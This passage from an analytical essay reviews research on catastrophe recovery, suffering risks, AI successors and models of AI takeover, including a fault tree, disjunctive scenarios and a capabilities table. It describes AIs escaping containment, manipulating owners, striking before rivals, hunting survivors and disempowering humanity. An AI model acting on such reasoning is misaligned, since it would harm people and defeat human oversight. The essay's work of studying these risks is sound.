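Baum and colleagues consider three possible fates for agriculture, with probabilities that add up to 1: survivors never lose it ($x$), lose it and later regain it ($y$), or lose it for good ($z$). They then do the same for industry, assuming that agriculture is present.

For agriculture, they judge $x$ to be substantial and $z$ much smaller. The first generations after a collapse would remember that farming works and would still have crops and livestock that people had spent thousands of years improving. Modern grains are available in every major region and store well. But intensive farming has damaged a lot of soil, and the most accessible phosphorus for fertiliser would be largely gone.

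If survivors did not recover farming quickly, they might have to wait for a suitable climate. Warm periods between ice ages come roughly every 100,000 years and last about 15,000. Humans with mental abilities like ours have lived through three of them, but agriculture arose only in the third, the present one, which has had an unusually stable climate. As a very rough starting point, Baum and colleagues suggest that one warm period in three is suitable. At those odds, there is a 13% chance that five in a row would be unsuitable, and five cycles take half a million years, a long time for a small population to survive. Greenhouse gases may prolong the current warm period by tens or hundreds of thousands of years, but in a hotter climate than the one in which farming began.

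Industry looks harder to keep or recover. The authors think survivors would have a fairly small chance of never losing it, and that if they did lose it, they would be about as likely to lose it for good as to get it back. Agriculture led to industry within a few thousand years, but only once, in Britain. China, India, Greece and Rome all had advanced agricultural civilisations with large trading networks but did not industrialise. Historians disagree about what made Britain different. Some emphasise expensive labour combined with cheap energy and capital, and others the scientific revolution and British institutions. If all of these were necessary, survivors would need a lot of luck to have them together again.

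They would also have to manage without the cheapest coal and the richest ores, which have already been used up. But ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined metal, rivers could supply power, and the ruins themselves would show that industry was possible. (They might also put people off, if survivors blamed industry for the disaster.)

One historical case of industrialisation is very little evidence, and it is weaker still because industry spread so fast from Britain that other countries had little time to invent it independently. The single origin may mean that industrialisation is a rare accident, or merely that Britain got there first. Baum and colleagues present their probabilities as tentative sketches, and the evidence on industry doesn't seem to support anything firmer.

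### A worked example with invented numbers

The steps can be combined into a chain. All the probabilities in this example are invented, though they follow the paper's rough ordering.

Suppose a catastrophe leaves some survivors, and there is a 90% chance that they form a viable population. If they do, the chance that they never lose agriculture is 50%, the chance that they lose and regain it is 40%, and the chance that they lose it for good is 10%. With agriculture in place, the corresponding figures for industry are 20%, 40% and 40%. The chance that the world ends up with an industrial civilisation is then

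$$0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.4) \times (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.486$$

or about 49%. The other possibilities are these:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The survivors soon die out | $1 - 0.9$ | 10% |
| They live on without agriculture | $0.9 \times 0.1$ | 9% |
| They farm but never regain industry | $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.4$ | 32.4% |
| They keep or regain industry | $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.6$ | 48.6% |

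Most of the loss comes from the step to industry. Halving the chance of permanently losing industry would raise the final figure from 48.6% to 64.8%, compared with 51.3% for halving the chance of permanently losing agriculture. If the real probabilities are close to these, a store of manuals and machine tools might do more for the long-term future than another store of seeds, provided that people live long enough to use it.

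### Is extinction in a class of its own?

Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars made extinction seem far worse than a war that 1% of people survive. Baum and colleagues conclude that extinction risks "may not be categorically more important" than the risks of large sub-extinction catastrophes. They reason that recovery is not guaranteed, with rebuilding industry the biggest obstacle, and that even if civilization recovered, it would probably expand into space later than it otherwise would have.

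In the invented example, suppose that nearly all the value of the future depends on having an industrial civilisation. Extinction loses all of that value, while the catastrophe loses about 51% of it on average. The catastrophe would then only have to be about twice as likely as immediate extinction to matter as much. If recovery were 95% likely, it would have to be twenty times as likely. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the probability of recovery, which nobody knows well.

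The conclusion also depends on ethics. Baum and colleagues reach it using one moral theory, which adds up everyone's welfare and counts future welfare as much as present welfare, and they stress that they chose this theory as an illustration. Someone who would be content with a small farming society that lasts for a million years would still consider extinction uniquely bad.

### Later work on recovery

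The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined the first part of the chain in more detail in a study of whether the collapse of civilisation would cause human extinction. She considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, the last two with damaged infrastructure and a severely disrupted climate. Even in the worst case, which leaves 800,000 survivors, she thought extinction within about a generation was "fairly unlikely". Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

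One of her main reasons is that survivors would be scattered. Imagine 8 million people in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and suppose that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.0003$$

or roughly 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the probability of extinction is 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups so large would nearly always fail. She also expects leftover supplies to give people between a year and a decade in which to learn how to feed themselves. Stranded explorers are a warning here, since well-equipped expeditions have starved in places where local people lived comfortably. But Rodriguez points out that there are probably one to two billion subsistence farmers, many of whom already have the skills they would need.

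Her argument makes the survival step look fairly strong. It does not cover whether the survivors would ever rebuild industry, or whether a second disaster might kill them.

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimated how long it would take to go from hunting and gathering back to industry in good conditions. He allows about 2,000 years to reach early farming, another 2,500 to reach a society like medieval England, and 500 more to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These estimates assume that recovery succeeds, and Jehn is much less sure that it would. Like Baum and colleagues, he finds industrialisation uncertain because it has a single origin. Unlike them, he also suspects that the first move into farming is improbable, since modern humans lived without it for most of their 200,000 years.

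The two views of farming may be closer than they look. Early humans took thousands of years to domesticate wild plants, but survivors of a modern collapse would probably start with domesticated ones. If they lost both the crops and the knowledge of how to grow them, Jehn's pessimism would be more justified.

The video channel A Happier World, summarising a chapter of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives a more hopeful view. It suggests that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, because the 80 million survivors would still have tools, buildings and written knowledge. The main obstacle it identifies is the loss of easily accessible coal, which Baum and colleagues also emphasise. Its historical examples, such as the rebuilding of Hiroshima within about a decade, are weak evidence for global recovery, because the rest of Japan and the world could still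 help.

*Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view, drawing on essays by Geruso and Spears and by Alexandrie and Eden to argue that populations do not automatically recover. Geruso and Spears also argue that technological progress depends on population, so a small population might stay both small and technologically stagnant. If, as a result, 99.9% of the people who would otherwise have lived never existed, the loss would be almost as great as in extinction. The post also supposes that disasters such as pandemics and nuclear wars are more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone. If both points are right, preventing permanent collapse could matter more than preventing extinction.

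This later work doesn't settle how likely industry is to recover, and more historical research may not either, because there is still only one case to study. The odds are not fixed, though. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, and treats both the fraction that recovers and the delay before recovery as things people can improve. It recommends seed vaults like the one in Svalbard, which holds over a million samples, and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge.

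Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, commented on A Happier World's summary that he considers extinction through collapse and permanent collapse both unlikely. He thinks it is more important to ask what ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. A civilisation that regained all its farms and factories under a much worse government would still count as a success under the 2019 recovery model.

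### Does the cause of a catastrophe matter?

Baum and colleagues expect disasters caused by transformative technologies to be more severe than others. But they also argue that catastrophes of the same severity are likely to follow broadly similar trajectories, whatever their cause. If so, AI catastrophes would be much simpler to study. They make one exception, for futures with so much suffering that life in them is worse than having no experience at all.

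Whether the claim holds depends on what "severity" means. If it means the number of deaths, the paper contains counterexamples. A pandemic leaves buildings and machines intact, while a nuclear war that kills the same number of people destroys cities and may block sunlight for years, so survivors of the pandemic would find it much easier to rebuild. If severity also includes damage to infrastructure, soil and climate, the claim is far more plausible, but only because severity then covers most of what affects recovery.

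An AI-assisted pandemic fits this broader version of the claim quite well. Suppose someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills 99.99% of the people on Earth. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that more than 800,000 people would still be alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Rodriguez's worst case has the same number of survivors, but also a ruined climate. It would make little difference to the survivors that an AI helped design the pathogen. As after other catastrophes, they would need to find food, maintain a large enough population, and restart farming and industry, and nobody would be trying to stop them.

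In a takeover, by contrast, the AI remains after the initial catastrophe. Vermeer and his colleagues thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, but that some communities would isolate themselves. To kill those people too, an AI would have to keep operating without human support and take further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer rightly treats this as an obstacle to extinction. But an AI that could do both would be much worse for survivors than a virus, because it could go looking for them.

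This undermines Rodriguez's calculation in particular. She warns that the 1 in 3,000 figure will be too low if the groups don't succeed or fail independently. An AI searching for survivors would threaten all the groups at once, unlike a regional drought. In the extreme case, where all 800 groups survive or perish together, the chance of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to 99%, the same as for a single group.

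### Recovery after an AI takeover

A takeover might kill very few people. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The bombing killed about 0.01% of the population, but the whole country lost control of its future. The reply argues that an AI in control of the world could later cause extinction by any means and over any timespan.

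The Netherlands regained its independence in 1945 because Allied armies defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside power to defeat it.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* very speculatively estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI systems took over. In the other 75% of cases, it estimates that about 35% of people would die on average, leaving roughly 65% alive. That is a higher proportion than in the mildest of Rodriguez's three catastrophes, for which she considers extinction exceedingly unlikely. Judged by survival alone, humanity would be in a good position to recover. But the author expects the survivors to remain disempowered, and suggests that an AI without complete dominance might kill most people to secure its hold on power. In that situation, a growing human population with its own industry could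 provoke an attack.

The recovery model can be adapted to a takeover by adding a factor for the chance that survivors are free to rebuild. This chance is close to 1 after a pandemic. With an invented figure of 10% for a takeover, and the other invented numbers unchanged, the chance that humans once again run an industrial civilisation falls from 48.6% to about 4.9%. Seed vaults and libraries would improve the other factors but would do little for this one, which depends on the AI's goals, how well it can watch people, and whether its control ever fails.

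The original analysis still applies fairly well to a takeover by an AI that needs people to run its power stations and make its chips. Such an AI could not outlast the collapse of industry for long. If it caused a collapse, through a mistake or in a struggle for control, it would probably stop working too, and the survivors would face the same task as after any other disaster.

The 2019 paper counts machine-led civilisations as human ones. If an AI could maintain its own industry, a graph of economic output might therefore show no catastrophe, even if the last people were living in a few guarded settlements. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this problem by counting permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and collapse. People under an AI's permanent rule might rebuild every farm and factory and still have no realistic way to regain control over their future.

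## Technological transformation trajectories in the 2019 paper: growth, delay and bad outcomes

A technological transformation could make civilisation much larger and happier, or so miserable that nobody would choose to live in it. In the good case there may be no reason to want the old civilisation back, whereas after a catastrophe the main question is how much of it returns. Baum and colleagues cover technological transformation more briefly than catastrophe. They describe some technologies that could cause such a transformation, sketch four ways civilisation might grow afterwards, and add that a curve can also fall below zero.

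### Which technologies could transform civilisation

Nanotechnology already has many uses, such as in sunscreens and textiles, but Baum and colleagues don't consider these transformative. They mean atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products with every atom in its intended place. The engineer Eric Drexler expects it to bring "radical abundance", with ample food, clean energy and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It could also mass-produce weapons. Some scientists doubt that it is feasible. Ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, already build molecules with this kind of precision, but that is weak evidence that a factory could make almost anything the same way.

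Biotechnology could transform civilisation through human enhancement. Cochlear implants already let deaf people hear, and some people take the drug modafinil to sharpen their thinking. Later techniques might produce new kinds of beings who outperform humans in many ways. AI could transform civilisation by solving many of its problems or by causing mass destruction. The three fields could also speed each other up. Biotechnology might help produce brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, and people might eventually upload their minds.

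Baum and colleagues think judgements about technological transformation trajectories are especially sensitive to small differences in ethics. Suppose everyone becomes an upload, and the uploads copy themselves until there are a trillion of them, all living contentedly in simulated worlds they believe to be real. Someone who adds up total welfare will see a huge improvement. Someone who cares about average welfare will want to know whether the uploads are happier than people are now. Someone who thinks a pleasant illusion is a poor substitute for reality will see mass deception. A nuclear war that killed half the world would look terrible on all three views, because it would lower nearly every measure of civilisation. A transformation can raise some measures and lower others, so judgements about it depend much more on which measures people care about.

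### Four ways to grow, and what a delay costs

Transformation and expansion into space could both make civilisation grow very fast, so Baum and colleagues use the same four curves for both. Each curve starts with exponential growth and has a second version that starts later. At time $t$, a civilisation without the delay has size $2^t$ and a delayed one has size $2^{t-n}$, where $n$ is the length of the delay. While both are growing exponentially, the civilisation without the delay is therefore $2^n$ times as large.

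Take a civilisation of size 1 that will double every decade once its transformation begins. The prompt version begins in year 0 and the delayed version in year 20, so $n$ is 2 (counting in decades) and the gap is $2^2 = 4$. By year 100 the prompt civilisation has doubled ten times and reached 1,024, while the delayed one has doubled eight times and reached 256. What happens next depends on the curve:

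| Curve | Prompt, year 200 | Delayed, year 200 | Lasting effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless growth | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | Four times smaller for ever |
| Growth to a size limit of 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | None after year 120 |
| Growth until year 100, then level | 1,024 | 256 | Four times smaller for ever |
| Growth until year 100, then a crash | 0 | 0 | About a quarter as much civilisation in total |

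If there is a limit to civilisation's size, the delayed civilisation catches up. It loses the equivalent of about twenty years at full size, however long it lasts. If it stays at its limit for a million years, that loss is about 0.002% of the total.

Which curve is realistic therefore matters a great deal. For a civilisation that stays on Earth, Baum and colleagues expect growth to a size limit, because Earth's matter and sunlight are limited, followed by a fall to zero when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. If that leaves 500 million years, a twenty-year delay loses one part in 25 million of the total. For a civilisation in space, they think some version of the fourth curve is most likely. The stars will stop shining in about $10^{14}$ years, and matter in its present form may eventually decay. Long before then, older regions would probably fill up, as under a size limit, while the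 frontier kept expanding.

Exponential growth in space probably can't last long anyway. A civilisation that doubled every decade would be about $10^{30}$ times larger after a thousand years. Baum and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect slower growth. Once a civilisation gets as much value as it can from each unit of space, it can grow only by spreading, and it can spread no faster than some maximum speed. At best it fills an expanding sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of time. The size of a delayed civilisation relative to a prompt one is then

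$$\left(\frac{t-n}{t}\right)^3$$

which gets closer to 1 as time passes. With a twenty-year delay, the delayed civilisation is about half the size of the prompt one after a century, 6% smaller after a thousand years, and 0.006% smaller after a million. The absolute gap keeps widening, so someone who adds up all welfare still counts an enormous loss, but it becomes a tiny share of the whole. The permanent fourfold gap comes from assuming exponential growth that either never ends or ends on a fixed date.

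These differences determine how much it is worth paying for caution. Suppose that a twenty-year delay would make a transformation more likely to go well, and that a bad transformation is worth nothing. If growth stops on a fixed date and the delay costs three quarters of the future, caution pays only if it makes a good outcome more than four times as likely, say by raising its chance from 20% to 85%. If the chance is already above 25%, no delay of that length can be worth it. On an Earth with a size limit, raising the chance by more than one part in 25 million would be enough. (Toby Ord later worked out general formulas for comparisons of this kind.)

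The fourth curve also assumes that the crash comes on a fixed date. That makes sense if the crash is the death of the stars. But if the technology itself causes the crash a century after it arrives, delaying the technology also delays the crash, and civilisation loses nothing in total.

### When the curve falls below zero

Quality of life, unlike population, can fall below zero. Baum and colleagues call an experience negative when, other things being equal, the person would rather be unconscious, as patients often would during surgery. They believe human life as a whole is clearly positive today, but think the total may already be negative if it includes the billions of animals in factory farms. Transformative technology could make human experience negative if it gave a sadist or a small ruling group power over everyone else. An AI meant to make people happier might do the opposite if its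 designers failed to explain human psychology to it.

On a graph, such a future is one of the four growth curves turned upside down, so the effects of delay are reversed. A twenty-year delay to endless exponential growth leaves a quarter of the suffering there would otherwise have been at any given time, and a crash ends the suffering.

Kaj Sotala, one of the fourteen people who wrote the 2019 paper, had already studied such futures in more detail. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Even if such suffering were rare, the number of minds affected could be very large. One published estimate is that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in agony, that would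 be $10^{16}$ minds, more than a million times the present population of Earth.

They distinguish three kinds of outcome:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population may suffer terribly, but that fraction is large enough to outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, at some point in time, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber those whose lives are mostly happy.
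- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the same is true of everyone who will ever live.

A galaxy in which 99% of people flourish could still be an astronomical suffering outcome. A dreadful century followed by a billion good years would be a net suffering outcome but not a pan-generational one. Classical utilitarians, who think happiness can make up for suffering, might accept either outcome if it were necessary for a much larger amount of happiness, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject both.

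Superintelligence could cause such suffering without any malice. Pain probably evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour, so a superintelligence might build worker robots that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them do their jobs. It might also run simulations of people that were detailed enough to be conscious, and delete them when it had finished its research. Sotala and Gloor also warn about a superintelligence whose values are nearly right. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. A system that gave too much weight to values like theirs could preserve a great deal of pain. A superintelligence with nearly right values might therefore cause more suffering than one with goals completely unlike ours.

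A well-designed superintelligence with enough power could also prevent two kinds of suffering. The first could arise if minds that ran as software competed for work and anxious minds turned out to be the most productive. Competition could then cause widespread suffering that nobody wanted. The second could arise if people created conscious characters for violent computer games.

Sotala and Gloor discuss some good arguments for optimism about how likely these outcomes are. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, and people who benefit from cruelty often give it up once a kinder method is cheaper, as may happen with meat grown from cells. Carl Shulman adds that if future civilisations could produce intense pleasure with as few resources as intense pain, even a slight preference for pleasure would leave more happiness than suffering overall. But there could still be an astronomical amount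 of suffering alongside the happiness. Some of it might be deliberate, because threatening to create suffering is a way to extort those who want to prevent it. Better technology has also enabled new cruelty in the past, as when advances in seafaring made the transatlantic slave trade possible.

Sotala and Gloor conclude that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks. They make a strong case for the severity, but their case on probability is much weaker because they describe several ways vast suffering could come about without estimating how likely any of them is. A later introduction, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, sorts the causes into unintended side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes that no agent controls. These categories are useful for dividing up the work, but they don't show how likely each cause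 is.

Even so, one interesting remedy is to give an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety tests. The fallback goal needs careful design, because if it were simply to reduce suffering, rival AI systems could get their way by threatening to cause suffering. Another interesting proposal, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is never to give an AI a complete description of what humans value. If an AI were trying to maximise such a description, a single reversed sign could make it pursue the worst possible world. An AI without the description would not know how to find that world.

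### What a total utilitarian should do first

Baum and colleagues also ask what people today should give priority to, given all these possible trajectories. Their answer uses the same moral theory as their comparison of extinction with smaller catastrophes. The theory, time-neutral total utilitarianism, counts non-human welfare as well as human welfare. They do not endorse it, and some of them disagree with it. They consider five candidate priorities, labelled A to E, and give the conditions for each in two places, which this table combines:

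| | Priority | When it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reduce the risk of human extinction | People can affect extinction risks, and smaller catastrophes would not change the long-term trajectory |
| B | Reduce the risk of catastrophes that would permanently end advanced civilisation | People can affect these risks, and survivors would be unlikely to recover |
| C | Bring about technological breakthroughs sooner and ensure that they improve welfare | People can influence breakthroughs, which can arrive before a catastrophe |
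| D | Settle space sooner and ensure that this improves welfare | People can influence space settlement, which can happen before a catastrophe or a technological breakthrough |
| E | Improve welfare in the near term | Present actions would not affect the long-term trajectory, or nobody understands their effects well enough to use them as a guide |

In practice, E gets the most attention. The status quo probably won't last, but E could still be right, since civilisation might be heading for a particular future whatever anyone does. Baum and colleagues reject this because they see many opportunities to affect catastrophes, technology and the settlement of space.

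One of the paper's reasons for tentatively preferring B to A is that even a successful recovery would cause delay. The growth curves weaken this reason. If civilisation eventually reaches a size limit and stays there for 500 million years, a 5,000-year recovery reduces the total by only 0.001%. The case for B then depends almost entirely on the possibility that survivors never rebuild industry.

The conditions for C and D seem too weak. Being able to influence a breakthrough is a reason to consider working on it, but not to put it ahead of preventing extinction. Each of these priorities also combines two aims that can conflict, because the quickest way to develop a technology may not be the best way to make sure it improves welfare. Under a size limit, making sure the technology improves welfare matters far more than developing it early. Speed matters more if a catastrophe is likely soon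 and the technology would help prevent it, or if space colonies would survive the catastrophe.

A and B also assume that the future is worth having. A total utilitarian who expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness would consider the loss of all future generations a good outcome. Baum and colleagues allow for negative trajectories, but their five priorities include preventing them only through the welfare clauses in C and D.

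### Does a civilisation of AI successors count?

The paper defines "human civilisation" broadly enough to include a world of machines without people. This is sensible because our descendants will probably evolve into another species over a million years, and Baum and colleagues did not want to keep stopping to ask whether a civilisation was still human. Even AI systems designed by other AI systems seem to fit the definition, since their origins still trace back to us.

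This works well for slow evolution or voluntary uploading. It works badly for an AI that kills everyone. Suppose that an AI does this, keeps the factories running, and spreads through space for a billion years. The class of this trajectory depends on what the graph measures:

| Measure | What the curve does | Class it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of *Homo sapiens* | Falls to zero | Catastrophe (extinction) |
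| Economic output | Grows enormously | Transformation, then astronomical |
| Human and machine welfare, if the machines live well | Grows enormously | Good transformation, then astronomical |
| Human and machine welfare, if the machines feel nothing | Falls to zero | Catastrophe |
| Human and machine welfare, if the machines mostly suffer | Falls far below zero | Transformation with negative value |

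An outside observer would see the same events in every row. The three rows about welfare differ only in what the machines feel, which may be very hard to find out. The total utilitarian of the previous section would have to consider the third row a great success if the machines' welfare were large enough. Baum and colleagues also note that technology might replace humanity with something superior and so greatly increase the value on Earth, though they call the idea controversial.

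Émile Torres, another of the paper's fourteen writers, has since criticised such broad definitions. In a Salon (2023) article, Torres distinguished terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for ever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The AI in the table causes terminal extinction but not final extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that two people can both want to avoid "human extinction" and still disagree completely, if one means the end of *Homo sapiens* and the other would count AI descendants as human. The second person might even be working to build the AI that would replace *Homo sapiens*.

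Torres also describes "equivalence views", on which the successors matter much less because extinction is bad only for the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Someone with this view can call the AI's massacre a catastrophe without deciding whether machines are human or happy, because a flourishing machine civilisation afterwards does nothing for the people who were killed. On "further-loss" views, the absence of humanity is also bad, so it matters whether the successors replace what is lost. They might replace the lost welfare and scientific discoveries, but perhaps not human friendships and jokes.

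Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, argues that replacement by AI is extinction even if the machines can do everything that we can. She says that those who disagree will find it hard to object to replacing ourselves on purpose if humanity is valuable only for its reasoning, culture and flourishing, and machines could have more of all three. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued for doing so, assuming that artificial beings would have much better lives. Finneron-Burns avoids this conclusion by including human bodies in her definition of humanity. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it can matter to us that humans write the music and make the discoveries, though it might not matter to the universe who does.

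Not everyone agrees, though. Chin and colleagues describe a growing movement of "AI successionists", who are open to digital species replacing humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who thought machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space. Finneron-Burns's definition also stretches the meaning of "extinction" about as far as other definitions stretch the meaning of "humanity". It requires flourishing as well as bodies, so humanity would be extinct in a world of 8 billion wretched people.

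It seems better to keep the measures separate. Sienicki and Sienicki do this when they treat the death of the last *Homo sapiens* and the collapse of civilisation as different outcomes, since either could happen without the other. With separate measures, the AI in the table causes both human extinction and a technological transformation. Whether the transformation makes up for the extinction is an ethical question that no definition should settle in advance.

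Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. An AI that killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation, he argues, so anyone who thinks a takeover is bad for the long-term future must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. He applies the same reasoning to extinction from other causes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none arose here again, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the chance that another civilisation would take our place is 75%. The 2019 definition excludes a civilisation built by another mammal species or by aliens, however good it was, because it would not trace back to people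 alive today, but includes one built by the AI that killed us.

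## Judging whether AI could cause a takeover catastrophe, 2017 to 2026

Whether an AI could take control is a more practical question than how bad a future under its control would be, which depends a good deal on ethics. Engineers had spent decades developing ways to study a similar question, how nuclear power stations might fail, and in 2017 two researchers applied one of these methods to superintelligence.

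### A fault tree for superintelligence

A fault tree places an accident at the top, its immediate causes below it, and their causes below them. An AND gate means that all the causes directly below it must occur to produce the event above, while an OR gate requires only one.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for one kind of accident, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself and it becomes a superintelligence. It gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a major global catastrophe. This happens only if six conditions all hold. Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities to them because many of the probabilities were highly uncertain, so the figures in this small version of the tree are invented. Each figure is the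 probability that a condition holds if all the ones above it do.

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| A self-improving AI could become superintelligent | 50% |
| People build a seed AI, either with a new design (50%) or by emulating a brain (20%) | 60% |
| Containment fails, because limits on self-improvement fail (80%) and so does the confinement of the finished superintelligence (50%) | 40% |
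| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 50% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 80% |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals | 100% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives a 4.8% chance of catastrophe. The 60% for building a seed AI comes from an OR gate. If the two routes are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which leaves a 60% chance that at least one does. The 40% for containment comes from an AND gate, so it is $0.8 \times 0.5$. The 100% for deterrence follows Bostrom, who argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence with such an advantage.

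A tree like this is most useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. Halving any of the six probabilities would halve the total. Closing one branch of an OR gate would reduce it much less. For example, if nobody could ever emulate a brain, the total would only fall from 4.8% to 4%. Barrett and Baum attached several interventions to particular branches, including review boards for risky research, confinement, and using some AIs to police others. They thought enhancing human abilities could help if the AI improved slowly enough for people to keep up, but not if it improved too fast for anyone to intervene.

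The choice between AND and OR gates can matter more than the numbers. The paper describes containment inconsistently, joining the two failures with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. "And" makes more sense, because a superintelligence that stays confined gains no advantage. An OR gate there would raise the chance that containment fails to 90% and the total to 10.8%.

Barrett and Baum didn't know which gate was right for safe goals, so they drew one marked "AND/OR?". Suppose the AI improves too fast for anyone to correct it, so safety depends on four measures that its designers build in beforehand. Each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one working measure is enough, people fail to give the AI safe goals only when all four measures fail, which has a probability of about 6%. If all four have to work, people fail about 94% of the time. The total risk is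 0.6% in the first case and 9% in the second, even though each measure is equally reliable in both.

Barrett and Baum also assumed, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not inherently catastrophic. In the comfortable future described in the first section, people could build a superintelligence, fail to contain it and permanently lose control of the world, and this would not count as a catastrophe in their model.

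### Many routes instead of one

A story that needs six things to go wrong invites the objection that each extra detail makes it less likely. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of a longer book chapter, accepts this objection to any single story. But "disjunctive" scenarios are alternatives, joined by "or", and it takes only one of them to cause a disaster. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe and each has a probability of just 3%, the chance that at least one happens is

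$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 0.14$$

or 14%. The routes do have to be different, though. Five descriptions of the same event would still have a probability of 3%, and routes that all depend on the same unlikely breakthrough would add up to much less than 14%.

Sotala found alternatives at nearly every step of the usual account of an AI takeover. An AI might not need to be superintelligent, because a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, could be enough. The skill it would need depends on the world's defences. A person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

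The AI might not need to escape either. Its owners could release it to make money, because they trusted it, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. They might also keep it officially confined as a company adviser, but if its advice had always been right, nobody would risk their job by ignoring it.

An AI might also act before it is strong enough to win. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over today, but expects a rival AI to cut that chance to 5% by next year. If it cares only about taking over, it should try now. Sotala therefore defined a *major strategic advantage* as enough power to pose a risk of serious global damage and at least ten million deaths. In one scenario, many fairly weak AIs rebel because each fears that another will get there first. People eventually contain them all, but after catastrophic damage. In another, companies and governments hand over one function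 after another to AIs that are very good at providing what people want, until the AIs make all the decisions.

Later work has continued to distinguish between these two kinds of story. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, each with its own path from hazard to harm.

### Baum's 2024 assessment of language models

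When ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, people began to worry that existing AI systems could take over. Baum responded by comparing the capabilities an AI would probably need to take over with those of large language models. He avoided the terms AGI and superintelligence because he wanted to know whether AI could take over, whatever level of intelligence that required.

For Baum, a takeover catastrophe is a takeover after which the AI systems use their control of the world in a way that causes catastrophe. He considered two classes of takeover:

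- In a *rapid single-system takeover*, one AI quickly gains enormous abilities, suppresses its human opponents and any rival AIs, and takes over alone. Baum's example is a language model that turns all the world's resources into a factory for predicting text more accurately, which happens to kill everyone.
- In a *gradual multi-system takeover*, people entrust more and more of the economy to a network of AI systems because it works well. Eventually they can't remove the systems without great suffering, and they lose oversight of them. The systems become erratic, and people can no longer get the resources they need to survive.

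(For a more detailed analysis of scenarios, he points to *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control*, which Kilian, Ventura and Bailey published in 2023.)

Baum then listed seven characteristics. The first six come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Baum warned that they might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

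| | Characteristic | What it means | What Baum found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Intelligence amplification | The AI increases its own abilities, for example by getting more computing power or changing its code | Models could help to improve themselves at narrow tasks, but industrial research and investment drove progress |
| C2 | Strategizing | It plans for distant goals, even against intelligent opponents | A major weakness |
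| C3 | Social manipulation | It gets people and institutions to help it, whether or not they realise | Promising, but models often made things up |
| C4 | Hacking | It exploits security flaws to pursue its goals | Useful to human hackers, but apparently unable to run operations alone |
| C5 | Technology research | It leads the development of new technologies, such as weapons | A tool for human scientists, and most capable when specially built for science |
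| C6 | Economic productivity | It earns money, or automates the economy until it no longer needs people | Useful to workers, but sold at large losses |
| C7 | Dangerous goals | It has goals that would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe | Unclear |

A simple equation connects them:

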